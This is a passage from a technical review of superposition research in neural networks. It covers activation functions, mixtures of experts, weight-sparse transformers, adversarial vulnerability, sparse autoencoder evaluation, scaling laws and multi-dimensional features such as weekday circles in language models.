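The main drawback is therefore the extra neurons. Giving every feature its own neuron took a layer more than eight times as wide as the input. Jermyn and colleagues tried to reduce the computation wide layers need by leaving out connections at random, but even modest sparsity raised the loss so much that dense layers did better with the same amount of computation. The method also failed when too many features were active, and with about 128 active in 64 dimensions, almost no monosemantic neurons remained. The input stayed in superposition throughout. The experiment shows that training can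 produce polysemantic neurons that a network doesn't need, but not how to keep features from sharing neurons when neurons are scarce.

### A different activation function

*Softmax Linear Units*, a 2022 paper from Anthropic, tested a new activation function, SoLU, in language models:

SoLU(x) = x · softmax(x)

The softmax of a neuron is the exponential of its value divided by the sum of the exponentials over the layer, so a large value on one neuron lowers the softmax of the others. Each neuron's value is multiplied by its softmax. In a layer of eight neurons, a feature that puts 4 on one neuron and 0 on the others comes out at about 3.5. A feature that puts 2 on each of four neurons and 0 on the others has the same length but comes out at only 0.44 on each of the four, so a feature keeps more of its size when it has its own neuron.

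In randomised and blinded tests, people could interpret substantially more of the neurons in SoLU models. But SoLU alone made a model perform like one 30–50% smaller, and the loss was greater in larger models, according to the paper as quoted in the forum post *Anthropic's SoLU (Softmax Linear Unit)*. Adding an extra LayerNorm, which rescales a layer's activations to a standard size, restored the performance and kept the gain in interpretability.

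The researchers came to suspect that the LayerNorm worked partly because it let superposition be "smuggled through in smaller activations". This is plausible because rescaling can restore a pattern of many small activations that SoLU has just shrunk. The paper's abstract warns that SoLU may make some features easier to interpret by hiding others and making them even harder to find. Counting interpretable neurons would not show whether this had happened.

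*Minor interpretability exploration 2*, an informal forum study, replaced the ReLU in the 2022 toy model with 26 other functions. Sigmoid extended superposition to many more neurons, but Tanh eliminated it, probably because Tanh passes small values, including negative ones, almost unchanged and so can't filter out interference. Removing superposition this way also removes the filtering that made the extra features readable.

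### Mixtures of experts

A mixture-of-experts model divides its neurons into blocks, called experts, and a router sends each input to only a few of them. Elhage and colleagues predicted that such models would have less superposition. An ordinary network computes every neuron for every input, although most features are absent, so letting rare features share neurons saves computation. If only active neurons required computation, replacing a neuron that serves five rare features with five separate neurons would require almost no extra computation.

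*Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts* (Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson, 2025) tested the prediction using small ReLU output models as experts. It compared a dense network with 20 dimensions to mixtures of 4, 10 and 20 experts with the same 20 dimensions in total, giving each 100 equally important features. The dense network represented the most features per dimension. That number fell as the number of experts rose, and in the mixtures it tended to stay close to one.

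Chaudhari and colleagues suggest in their abstract that this needn't reduce performance, but the dense network had a lower loss at every level of sparsity. They put the difference at about 0.03 to 0.08, and it shrank as they added experts. The comparison favours the dense network in one respect, because the mixtures used only a fifth to a quarter of their experts on each input. When the number of *active* parameters was kept equal instead, in tests with two or three features, adding experts lowered the average loss. So whether a mixture reduces performance depends on whether memory or computation is the limit, much as the 2022 argument implied.

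Adding experts also replaced the abrupt switches of the phase diagram with mostly gradual changes, and some superposition remained. Across 100 trained models with ten experts each, no feature had a direction of its own in 461 of the 1,000 experts. Chaudhari and colleagues describe a mixture that would avoid superposition completely, with one expert for every possible set of active features. For 100 features with five active, this would require about 75 million experts. They caution that their results may not carry over to large language models, many of which are mixtures of experts.

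### Language models with mostly zero weights

The most thorough attempt in language models restricts the connections. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained models on Python code and, after each training step, set all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. A neuron with so few connections can't easily take part in many features, and a feature can't easily spread over many neurons.

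To measure the effect, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks, such as closing a string with the type of quotation mark that opened it. For each task they searched for the smallest part of the model, or circuit, that could still do it with every other component frozen at its average activity. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models with the same loss on the training data.

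The circuit for quotation marks has only nine connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head, which moves information between positions in the text, uses the detector to find the mark and copies its type to the place where the string ends. Removing the few components of such a circuit severely damaged performance on its task.

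Weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, both to train and to run, a far larger penalty than SoLU's. At a fixed size, making the weights sparser gave smaller circuits but a higher loss. Widening the model without adding nonzero weights gave smaller circuits and a lower loss, but Gao and colleagues couldn't keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Some superposition also remained, especially in harder tasks, where concepts were still spread over several components that also had other functions. This may be because a little sharing is always useful, or because the models were too narrow.

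Later work has strengthened the evidence that weight-sparse transformers are interpretable. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) found that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights each have an understandable role, far more than in dense models. But in November 2026, *Understanding AI from the Inside* still listed the extra computation and the limit of tens of millions of nonzero weights as unsolved problems.

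Because of the compute required, Gao and colleagues don't expect anyone to train a leading model this way. They also tried training a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with learned maps that translate between the two models' activations. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the dense model's activations, the dense model became much more likely to choose the other mark. A similar test on a second task had a weaker effect. This approach is close to the mixed strategy of 2022, except that the dense model keeps its superposition and the sparse model helps researchers interpret it.

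### Why overlap makes a network easier to attack

Elhage and colleagues had also named adversarial training, meaning training on inputs altered to cause errors, as a way to control superposition. The reason is visible in the ReLU output model. Before the bias and the ReLU, the reading of feature i is Σ_j (W_i·W_j)x_j. Suppose an attacker may change the input by a vector of length ε. The most effective attack changes each x_j in proportion to W_i·W_j. If W_i has length one, the reading moves by

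ε √(Σ_j (W_i·W_j)²) = ε/√D_i

where D_i is the feature dimensionality. For a feature with its own dimension, the shift is ε. For a feature with a tenth of a dimension, it is about 3.2ε, and the squared error is ten times as large. On ordinary inputs, few of the overlapping features are active and their false signals partly cancel, but an attacker can make them all push in the same direction.

Elhage and colleagues used attacks of this form, 10% as long as the average input, and chose the feature for which the attack did the most damage. Vulnerability rose more than threefold as superposition formed and closely followed the number of features per dimension. Adversarial training reduced superposition, but eliminated it only when the attacks were 80% as long as the input.

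Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, repeated the test with a gradient-based attack on networks with 100 features and 20 dimensions. Making the features sparser increased both superposition and vulnerability, apart from a dip where the features formed opposite pairs. Since sparsity also changes the inputs, this result alone doesn't show that superposition caused the vulnerability. They then used adversarial training on data of the same sparsity, and the networks became more robust and represented fewer features per dimension. Many were more robust than expected from their remaining superposition, so the arrangement of the features probably matters as well as their number.

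Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, built a cleaner test in which each input contains evidence for several classes and the correct answer is the class with the largest total. After an attack, they can recalculate the correct answer to confirm that it hasn't changed and the network's answer has. When the network had as many dimensions as classes, none of 1,000 attacks succeeded at any attack size tested. Adding classes while keeping the number of dimensions fixed made the network steadily less robust.

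They also predicted that the best attack for moving an input from class A to class B would change the evidence for each class according to how well that class's direction lines up with the difference between B's direction and A's. Attacks found by gradient descent matched this prediction closely, with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97 (1 would be identical).

The same theory explains why an attack on one network often works on another. When strong correlations in the data forced separately trained networks into the same arrangement of classes, 98% of attacks transferred. With independent inputs, the arrangements differed and only 5% of attacks transferred.

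### Evidence from image classifiers and rival explanations

The evidence for larger networks is less direct. Gorton and Lewis compared versions of the image classifier ResNet18 that other researchers had trained against attacks of different strengths. Sparse autoencoders reconstructed the activations of the more robust versions more accurately. Gorton and Lewis took this as a sign of less superposition and could think of no other explanation, but activations that vary along fewer directions would also be easier to reconstruct. They also found that a strong attack raised the average number of active autoencoder features in the last stage from 126 to 351, as one would expect if attacks exploit many small overlaps.

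Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers with a narrow layer just before the output to control how much the class directions overlapped. One attack that made a network classify a truck as a car also raised the score for "ship" and lowered the score for "horse", as expected from the overlaps. Across attacks on networks with ten classes, the correlation between predicted and actual side effects was 0.89 when the narrow layer had two dimensions and 0.16 when it had ten. Strong weight decay had a similar effect without a narrow layer, because it made the network use fewer dimensions.

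These correlations concern the form of the attacks. With ten dimensions, the overlaps explained little of that form, but attacks still succeeded, so something else must also make these networks vulnerable. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability but not necessary, whereas Gorton and Lewis take seriously the possibility that it is the main cause.

Several other explanations of adversarial examples don't need superposition. Goodfellow and others attribute them to networks behaving almost linearly, so that tiny changes to thousands of pixels add up. Others point to the shape of the boundaries between classes or to the geometry of high-dimensional spaces. Ilyas and others attribute them to non-robust features, which are useful but fragile patterns in the images. In their best-known experiment, they altered images so that one network assigned them to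 the wrong class, labelled the images with that class, and trained a new network on them. The new network still classified ordinary images correctly, so the alterations must have contained real information about the classes.

Gorton and Lewis reply that an attack through superposition would also contain such information, because it activates combinations of useful features that interfere with each other. Stevinson and colleagues suggest that the same pattern could be robust in one network and fragile in another, depending on which directions the pattern's representation overlaps with. Either account would partly answer the 2022 question about non-robust features, but the experiment by Ilyas and others doesn't distinguish either from the original explanation. Robust networks tend to be less accurate and easier to interpret, but this doesn't distinguish the explanations either. Elhage and colleagues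 had already noted that it would follow from superposition.

To show that superposition causes vulnerability in a large model, researchers would have to change the amount of superposition, keep the data and accuracy the same, and measure robustness. Neither study did this, and neither tested language models. Gorton and Lewis say they have no way to control superposition in real models, and Stevinson and colleagues altered only small image classifiers.

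Weight-sparse models might allow such a test, but they also show that some failures have other causes. One circuit Gao and colleagues analysed estimates how deeply lists are nested by averaging a bracket signal over the whole text. They predicted that a very long list would dilute the average and make the model close a nested list with too few brackets, and it did. The same inputs also caused errors in dense models of similar ability. Averaging can explain this error without interference between features.

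## Do language models store features as the toy models do?

The four observations that Elhage and colleagues offered in support of their toy models were a weak test of them. Polysemantic neurons are common in the later layers of InceptionV1 and in the early layers of language models, and in both cases they proposed that features are rarer in those layers. Nobody had measured how rare the features were, so the theory could have explained either trend in either kind of network.

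A later experiment weakened this evidence further. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes models trained so that only one neuron could be active at a time. This constraint rules out superposition, but the neurons were still polysemantic.

The usual loss for language models, −ln of the probability that the model gives to the correct next token, can favor a polysemantic neuron even when the features it fires for never occur together. Suppose four features are equally common, never occur together, and each determine the next token. The model has one neuron, which is either on or off. If the neuron fires only for feature A, the model can predict A's token with certainty, but the rest of the time it can only give each of the other three tokens a probability of 1/3, so the average loss is (3/4) ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron fires for both A and B, the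 model can always give the correct token a probability of 1/2, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69.

Bricken and colleagues concluded that sparse activity alone can't make each neuron in a language model represent a single feature. They turned to estimating the features of ordinary models after training.

### How sparse autoencoders estimate features

A sparse autoencoder approximates each activation vector x of a layer as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

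x ≈ b + Σ_i f_i(x) d_i

Each d_i is a direction of length one, and f_i(x) is the estimated strength of feature i on this input. The autoencoder calculates these strengths with one linear map and a ReLU:

f(x) = ReLU(W_e(x − b) + b_e)

Training the autoencoder minimises the squared error of the approximation plus a penalty on the sum of the strengths, which keeps most of them at zero. The toy model compresses known sparse features into a vector, whereas the autoencoder is used to find sparse features that could have produced a given compressed vector.

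A single ReLU step is about as powerful as one of the network's own layers. More powerful decoding methods exist, but Bricken and colleagues worried that these might recover features the network itself can't access.

They studied a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons. One neuron responded to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. They trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 directions on 8 billion activation vectors, and many of the directions responded to one recognisable thing, such as DNA sequences or legal language. In 2024, Templeton and others at Anthropic extracted millions of interpretable features from Claude 3 Sonnet, a much larger model (recounted in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues, 2025). OpenAI researchers got similar results with GPT-4.

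These results showed that the method works on large models and that many learned directions are easier to interpret than neurons. The results are weaker evidence for superposition, because the researcher chooses the size of the dictionary. An autoencoder with 131,072 entries can return that many directions whether or not the model has that many features. Bricken and colleagues left open whether models really consist of features or features are only a convenient description. They also looked for a simple score that would show whether an autoencoder was working, but found none that satisfied them.

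### Dictionaries held near random directions

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested how informative the usual scores are. They first made artificial data from 3,200 random feature directions in 100 dimensions, with 20 features active on average. They gave four types of autoencoder the correct numbers of dictionary entries and active features.

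When all features were equally common, three of the four types explained about 67% of the variance but found almost none of the features. One of the three had directions close to only 3 of the 3,200 features. The fourth type, TopK, which allows a fixed number of active entries on every input, found 99.9% of the features.

When the frequencies varied by a factor of about 20,000, all four autoencoders explained about 71% of the variance. TopK found 43% of the features, and the other three found 7–9%, almost all of them among the most common. With this spread of frequencies, the most common 8% of features account for about 55% of all activations, so an autoencoder can explain much of the variance while missing most features.

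This test was demanding because 100 dimensions is close to the point where features become hard to decode even if their directions are known. The theory of large toy models puts this critical width, E log(n/E), at about 102 for these settings. Autoencoders may perform differently on a layer well above the critical width, but the failures show that a good reconstruction is not evidence that an autoencoder has found the right features.

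For real models, where nobody knows the true features, Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary autoencoders with deliberately handicapped ones. In the most important comparison, each dictionary direction started at random and had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point. They trained these autoencoders on the open models Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B, and used four standard tests:

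| Test | Ordinary dictionary | Held near random directions |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Accuracy of written descriptions | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting a concept from one direction | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Editing one fact without changing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

For the second test, a language model wrote a short description of the texts that activate a direction most strongly. A second model then used the description to predict which of 100 texts would activate it, where guessing would be right 50% of the time. The editing test changed the features of a word such as "Paris" so that the model would place the city in Japan but still say its people speak French.

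Dictionaries whose directions were fixed did worse on most tests. They explained only 58% of the variance, and their editing scores were around 0.6. They still detected concepts well, and in one setting they matched the ordinary dictionary. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that some of the tens of thousands of directions will match a given concept by chance.

The near-random dictionaries also had more freedom to learn than their name implies. A direction that must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its starting point can still turn by up to 37°. That is enough to reach a cosine of 0.6 with a true feature perpendicular to the starting point, whereas two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02. So the comparison shows that the tests hardly distinguish a direction that matches a feature from one only partly aligned with it, not that random directions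 are as good as learned ones.

Korznikov and colleagues likewise describe their result as a criticism of the tests, not a final judgement on autoencoders. There is also some evidence that dictionaries reflect what a model has learned, since Borobia and colleagues found that dictionaries for a trained model differed in geometry from those for a randomly initialised copy. Still, finding interpretable directions with an autoencoder is not enough to conclude, as people commonly do, that a model must store features in superposition. The autoencoder assumes that activations are sparse sums of directions, and it can score well even when its directions are wrong.

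Shi and colleagues grade claims about features by strength, from claims that a feature is present in a layer to claims that it explains what the network computes. They require an intervention for the strongest claims. But the near-random dictionaries passed the editing test too, which is an intervention, so interventions also need a control such as a near-random dictionary.

### Does superposition shrink with scale?

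*Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* approaches this 2022 question through language models' loss. It starts from two regimes in the ReLU output model, where the frequency of the i-th most common feature is proportional to i^(−α).

With weak superposition, the model represents only about m features, the most frequent ones, and the loss comes from the features it drops. Adding up their frequencies gives a loss that falls as m^(−(α−1)) for α above 1. With strong superposition, the model represents every feature and the loss comes from overlaps between them. Squared overlaps are about 1/m, so the loss falls as 1/m, whatever the exact frequencies. In toy models with 10,240 features, three very different frequency curves gave exponents between 0.89 and 1.01. Guo and colleagues later found that the 1/m law holds only above the critical width.

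To apply this to language models, the study treated every token in the vocabulary as a feature. The token's direction is its row in the output matrix, which turns the last layer's activity into scores for the next token. The study evaluated the OPT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia families, from about 100 million to 70 billion parameters, on four text collections, and fitted

loss = C/m^a + constant

The constant covers everything that doesn't depend on model size, such as the unpredictability of the text, and it differs between model families and collections. The fitted exponent a was 0.91 ± 0.04, and published results for the Chinchilla models imply 0.88 ± 0.06. With an exponent of 0.91, doubling the width multiplies the size-dependent part of the loss by 0.53, compared with 0.5 under an exact 1/m law.

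Token frequencies have an α close to 1. Under weak superposition, that α would make the loss fall very slowly with width, so the fit supports strong superposition if tokens are the right features to count.

That assumption is the main weakness. A language model must be able to output any token, and GPT-2 Small has far more tokens than dimensions, so the token directions have to overlap. The study's evidence for strong superposition was that every token had a row of substantial length. Random rows would pass the same test, and their squared overlaps would also be about 1/m. Superposition is therefore close to certain for tokens, but this tells us little about features such as a text being a legal contract.

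The exponent could also have other causes. Larger models are deeper as well as wider, and the study couldn't separate the effects of depth and width. Its explanation assumes that the loss from limited depth falls at a similar rate to the loss from limited width. Another theory also predicts a loss proportional to 1/m, because wider networks average out noise over more copies of the same computation. According to the study, that theory applies mainly to networks with more parameters than they need.

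If we count only tokens, superposition shrinks as models get wider, because the vocabulary stays about the same size. GPT-2 Small has about 65 tokens per dimension, and a model with the same vocabulary and 8,000 dimensions would have about six. Tokens would stop overlapping only once the width reached the size of the vocabulary, about 50,000. But larger models presumably also represent more features of other kinds, and nobody knows whether their number grows faster or slower than the width.

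The study also found that, in its toy models, stronger superposition gave a lower loss at the same width. It therefore proposes training methods that encourage superposition, so that smaller models can match larger ones. This proposal runs against the 2022 hope of removing superposition.

### Importance and sparsity curves

Because of the 1/m law, inferring these curves from the losses of networks of different sizes looks much harder than it did in 2022. With weak superposition, one can tell from the exponent how quickly feature frequencies fall. With strong superposition, the exponent stays near 1 for any α up to about 1.5, so very different frequency curves would produce nearly the same exponent.

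For tokens, we can count frequencies directly. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* counted a million tokens for each of 16 combinations of text collection and tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens), and found that a token's frequency is roughly proportional to 1/rank. This is a sparsity curve, but it describes the text and can be measured without a network.

Researchers can also use autoencoders to estimate curves for other features. Bereska and colleagues used existing autoencoders for Pythia-70M, a small open language model, to measure each dictionary entry's share of the total activation. The shares followed a power law, with a few entries accounting for much of the activation and many smaller ones making up the rest.

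This share combines how often an entry is active with how strongly it activates, so it isn't a sparsity curve. It also isn't an importance curve in the 2022 sense, which would measure how much the model's loss depends on each feature. The tail is the least reliable part, because autoencoders missed the rare features in the artificial data.

### Measuring superposition

Bereska and colleagues used the same shares to measure superposition in a layer with N neurons. If entry i has share p_i, they calculate the entropy H = −Σ p_i ln p_i and define

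F = e^H

as the number of effective features. Four entries with equal shares give F = 4. If one of the four has 70% of the activation and the others have 10% each, F is only about 2.6. They say that a layer is in superposition when F/N is above 1.

They tested the measure on 100 toy models, each with 20 features and five neurons. The values they estimated with an autoencoder correlated at 0.94 with values calculated from the toy models' known weights. The measure therefore ranks toy models well by how much superposition they have.

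In larger networks, the count depends on the autoencoder. When the sparsity penalty was weak, the count kept growing with the dictionary, because the autoencoder split single features into several entries. With a stronger penalty, it levelled off. For one layer of Pythia-70M, the paper gives both 5,600 and 10,000 effective features, or about 11 and 20 per neuron. Bereska and colleagues recommend using the counts to compare networks measured in the same way, not as literal numbers of features.

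One such comparison complicates the link between superposition and robustness. If superposition makes networks vulnerable, adversarial training should reduce it. Bereska and colleagues found that adversarial training cut the number of effective features by up to 60% when image classifiers had to separate ten classes, but as much as doubled it when they had to separate only two. Wider networks also tended to gain features. Bereska and colleagues suggest that a network with spare capacity adds features to resist attacks, while one without it has to drop some.

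An F/N above 1 doesn't prove superposition. Suppose a layer has two neurons and represents the day of the week as a position on a circle. An autoencoder could learn one entry for each day, which would give F = 7 and F/N = 3.5. But if the day of the week is a single two-dimensional feature, the layer's two dimensions are enough to represent it without superposition.

A conclusive test would need a list of features fixed in advance, more features than dimensions, and a decoder that recovers each feature to a stated accuracy. Researchers can meet these requirements for tokens but not yet for the features that interest them most.

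### Opposite pairs, polygons and circles

Of their toy-model results, Elhage and colleagues least expected the pairs, triangles and pentagons to generalise. There is still no clear report of these shapes in a language model, and there is little theoretical reason to expect them. Opposite pairs hold only two features per dimension, while GPT-2 Small has 65 tokens per dimension, and the shapes are already hard to find in large toy models.

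The 1/m law for average squared overlaps can't settle the matter. If 2m features form m opposite pairs, with each pair perpendicular to the others, their average squared overlap is 1/(2m−1), which is the Welch minimum. Researchers would have to look at the whole distribution of overlaps, where opposite pairs would appear as a group of values near −1.

Language models do contain regular shapes of another kind. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024), Engels, Michaud and colleagues found that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B arrange the days of the week in a circle, and likewise the months of the year, both in calendar order. GPT-2 also has a circle for the years of the twentieth century.

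They found the circles by grouping the directions in an autoencoder's dictionary. Two directions could describe any point in a plane, but both would be active almost all the time, which the sparsity penalty discourages. The autoencoder is likely to learn many directions in the same plane instead, each for a small part of the circle. These directions have high cosine similarities, so they form a cluster.

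Any collection of features spans several dimensions, so Engels and colleagues had to define a truly multi-dimensional feature. They required that no rotation or shift could split it into two parts that are statistically independent or that never occur together. For example, latitude and longitude can form a two-dimensional feature that splits into independent parts, and dog breeds with one direction each are parts that don't occur together. In their tests, the weekday circle was harder to split in either way than typical clusters. They also changed the circles inside Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, and the results indicated that the models use them to add days or months.

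They therefore revised the superposition hypothesis to say that a layer's activity is a sum of many sparse features, each of which may have several dimensions, and that the subspaces of different features are nearly perpendicular. This keeps the toy models' account but replaces single directions with small subspaces.

### One weekday feature or seven

Based on the toy models, the days could instead be seven features that share two dimensions. They can share easily because a text usually mentions one day at a time. If their directions form a regular heptagon, a day has a value of 1 along its own direction and 0.62 along its neighbours', so a threshold of 0.8 identifies it.

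But this doesn't explain the calendar order. If the days were equally common and never occurred together, swapping Tuesday and Friday would leave the toy model's loss unchanged, so something has to favour placing neighbouring days together. Prieto and colleagues showed that co-occurrence in text can produce calendar order for months, and a need to count days forward could also produce it.

In *Spokes, not a Ring* (October 2026), Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim tested whether the positions between the days on the ring mean anything. They gave Llama-3.1-8B sentences such as "On Tuesday, she missed her train", moved the activations at the weekday in equal steps around the ring, and measured the effect on later layers and on the output.

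When they did this in an early layer, the effect changed in steps, with little change near each day and rapid change in between. Sensitivity to small changes was lowest in seven regions, one at each day, which extended outwards like spokes. Earlier studies had found such stable regions around naturally occurring activations. The response was smoother in layers near the output, which may explain why Wurgaft and others (2026) had seen gradual changes when they steered a late layer.

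Engels and colleagues reported that early times of day shift a weekday's position on the ring towards the previous day and late times shift it towards the next, as if the ring represented continuous time. Gupta and colleagues found the same trend for clock times, but the shifts were at most 6.3°, while neighbouring days are 44° to 60° apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size. Moving the activity along the ring had almost no effect on the hour the model predicted, whereas moving it along a separate time direction changed the prediction by one to two hours.

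In almost 50,000 excerpts of natural text that end in a weekday, the activity still formed seven clusters with little in between. When a sentence left the day uncertain, the activity moved mainly along the spokes rather than around the ring.

The experiment is strong evidence against a continuous weekday ring, at least in the models tested. It doesn't fully decide between one feature and seven, since a single feature can have seven possible values. If a model adds days by using the angles between them, it uses the plane as a unit even though only seven points in it occur. Gupta and colleagues also cite Feucht and others (2026), who found that a model can represent a cyclic concept as a circle without using the circle for its calculation. The answer may therefore differ between tasks. It changes the feature count, because the same plane holds either one feature or seven, which is 3.5 per dimension.

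The same problem arises for other curved arrangements. Researchers have reported a helix for numbers and structured representations of places and times. According to Gupta and colleagues, Bhalla and others (2026) treat such continuous curved sets as the objects that feature discovery should recover. But researchers usually fit the curve through a limited number of observed points, and the weekday result shows that the space between those points can be empty. If a curve really is continuous, an autoencoder can approximate it with ten directions or a thousand, so no particular number of directions is correct.

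### Where the toy assumptions fail

The standard toy model assumes features that are independent, one-dimensional and sparse, and none of these assumptions holds for language models in general.

The assumption that features occur independently is clearly wrong for words. Correlations between features change the geometry, as in the experiments by Prieto and colleagues, and undermine capacity estimates that treat the active features as a random selection. Nobody has shown how much capacity a language model gains or loses as a result.

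The toy models predict that features that often occur together should be perpendicular. Texts often mention both clock times and weekdays, and in the weekday study the main direction for clock time was at an angle of 88° to the weekday plane. This fits the prediction, but it is no evidence that training separated the two, because a random direction in Llama's 4,096 dimensions would typically be about 89° from any given plane.

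If features can have several dimensions, a formula that counts directions no longer gives the number of features. Nearly perpendicular subspaces can still share a layer, and Engels and colleagues derived upper and lower bounds on how many fit. The arguments about interference therefore still roughly apply, but the phase diagrams and polygons were worked out for features that each have one strength and one direction.

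Some features, such as a token's position in the text, aren't sparse at all. Nanda's question of whether position gets its own dimensions has only a partial answer. Earlier work found that GPT-2's learned position vectors form a helix, which fits into a few dimensions, but this doesn't show whether other features also use those dimensions.

Bereska and colleagues reduced the number of dimensions in small transformers that reverse or sort short sequences. The number of effective features never exceeded the number of dimensions, and the networks stopped working when compressed further. The researchers attribute this to the features being dense, meaning active on most inputs. This agrees with the toy models, where features also stop sharing dimensions when they are dense.

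The capacity formulas depend on how many sparse features are active at once, which is still unknown. In an autoencoder, the researcher sets this number directly or adjusts it through the sparsity penalty. Korznikov and colleagues trained dictionaries of 73,728 directions for Gemma-2-2B, with 80 to 320 active on each token. Ignoring constants, the formula E log(n/E) gives a width of about 550 for 80 active features and about 1,700 for 320. Gemma's 2,304 dimensions are enough for either, so we can't use the formula to tell which number is closer to the truth.

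## Do language models compute in superposition?

A language model could store thousands of overlapping features and still use a separate neuron for every function it computes. To show that it computes in superposition, researchers need to find a nonlinear function of a layer's inputs, show that the neurons computing it also compute other functions, and show that later layers depend on the result. The last step is needed because the model may not use every function that can be read from a layer. Even untrained random layers make the AND of every pair of features readable. Researchers would also have to count the functions, since the full claim is that a layer computes more functions than it has neurons.

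### Compound words in Pythia

The tokens "social" and "security" mean something different together than apart. To recognise the phrase, a layer must compute the AND of the previous token and the current one. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) searched for neurons that do this in the Pythia language models, using sparse probes, which are limited to a few neurons each. The study covered over 100 features in seven models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

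For each of 21 compound words, many single neurons almost perfectly separated the phrase from pairs containing only one of its words. On a wider range of text, the same neurons also fired for many unrelated phrases. For example, three neurons in one layer respond to "social security", but each can respond even more strongly to something else. Their summed activity still separates the phrase almost perfectly from every other token combination in the data because the other inputs rarely activate all three, which is how a codeword works in the theoretical constructions.

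Phrases are also an easy case for superposition. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 2.5 billion pairs, but only one pair ends at each token, so no two of these features are ever active at once.

Gurnee and colleagues suggested that combining tokens into phrases is one of the main functions of the early layers. In support, they found that neurons in roughly the first quarter of the layers tend to have large input weights and strongly negative biases. This is weak evidence that features share neurons, because a neuron that computes a single AND also needs a negative bias. Their probing results are stronger evidence. Probes for compound words needed about as many neurons in large models as in small ones, so these features didn't seem to get dedicated neurons as the models grew.

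The study didn't test whether later layers use the combined signal from the "social security" neurons. It did test this for neurons that seem to respond to a single context, such as French text. Setting one French neuron to zero raised the loss on French by 8% in the smallest model and by 0.2% in the largest. The 21 phrases are also far fewer than the neurons in a layer. Three years later, *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, 2026) still described the evidence for computation in superposition in language models as only theoretical.

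### Connections that are only interference

Researchers could also look for shared computation in the weights by calculating how strongly each feature in one layer affects each feature in a later one. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) explain in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* why the result is hard to interpret. Their paper is an informal note from Anthropic, and they ask readers to have low confidence in its claims.

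If features overlap, the connection between two of them combines what the network has learned with an accidental contribution from the overlap, which Olah and colleagues call an interference weight. In the ReLU output model, the interference weights are the off-diagonal entries of WᵀW, and the intended connections are on the diagonal. The first example Olah and colleagues give has 100 features in 20 dimensions. If all directions have length one, the Welch bound implies that the squared interference weights of a feature add up to at least 100/20 − 1 = 4 on average, while the square of its intended connection is 1.

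When they trained two of these models from different random starts, the intended weights matched but the interference weights didn't. Bricken and colleagues had seen a similar pattern when they compared the connections from features to output tokens in two one-layer language models. So interference weights probably occur in language models too.

Discarding small weights doesn't solve the problem, because some intended weights in the language model were no larger than the interference. Olah and colleagues reproduced this in a toy model with 128 features in 16 dimensions, though the resemblance didn't last when they trained the model to convergence. The more principled tests they propose include comparing the weights with those of a model that has a dimension for every feature, and removing each connection to measure the change in loss. But ten million features in each of two layers have 10¹⁴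 possible connections, far too many to test individually.

A circuit that holds for all inputs must include every connection that could matter on some input, so it picks up a lot of interference. On any single prompt, most features are inactive and their connections carry no signal. Anthropic's team turned to attribution graphs, which trace how the features active on one prompt led to the output. Each graph explains only its own prompt, but Olah and colleagues say the team chose this method mainly to avoid interference weights. They think safety research can probably ignore these weights, but they aren't fully convinced, because the connections are real and may contribute to adversarial examples.

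Interference weights aren't evidence of shared computation, because they appear in the ReLU output model, which only stores and reconstructs its features. Storage alone could therefore produce dense connections.

### Signs of error correction

Computing in superposition should also affect how a model handles noise. According to the theory of Hänni and colleagues, a deep network that computes this way must remove interference from its activations between layers while keeping the features. It should therefore react more to a change along a feature's direction than to an equally large change that mixes several features.

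Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim tested this on Google's open model Gemma-2-9B. For the last token of each of 30 short prompts, they rotated the activity in an early layer towards a chosen direction without changing its length, and measured how far the activity in the second-to-last layer moved. Small rotations had almost no effect, but larger ones eventually pushed the response over a threshold.

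They then compared single directions with mixtures of two. Suppose a change must have size a₁ along one direction, or a₂ along the other, to reach the threshold. For mixtures that just reach it, with components a and b, they fitted the exponent p (no relation to the sparsity p) in

(a/a₁)^p + (b/a₂)^p = 1

If p = 2 and the two directions are equally sensitive, an even mixture must be as large as a change along either direction to produce the same response. If p is above 2, the mixture must be 2^(1/2 − 1/p) times as large, which is about 6% larger at p = 2.4 and at most 41% larger for any p. Superposition would require the response to favour many more than m directions over their mixtures in m dimensions, which is impossible with p = 2 because the response is then a quadratic function of the change.

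| Directions | How the researchers chose them | Mean p | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | difference between matched prompts, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home" | 2.42 | 2.29–2.62 |
| Autoencoder | most active directions in a sparse autoencoder's dictionary | 2.28 | 2.14–2.47 |
| MELBO | search for directions with a large effect on later layers | 2.21 | 2.01–2.42 |
| Random differences | difference between randomly paired prompts | 2.05 | 2.00–2.10 |
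| Principal components | main axes of variation in the activity | 2.03 | 1.94–2.12 |
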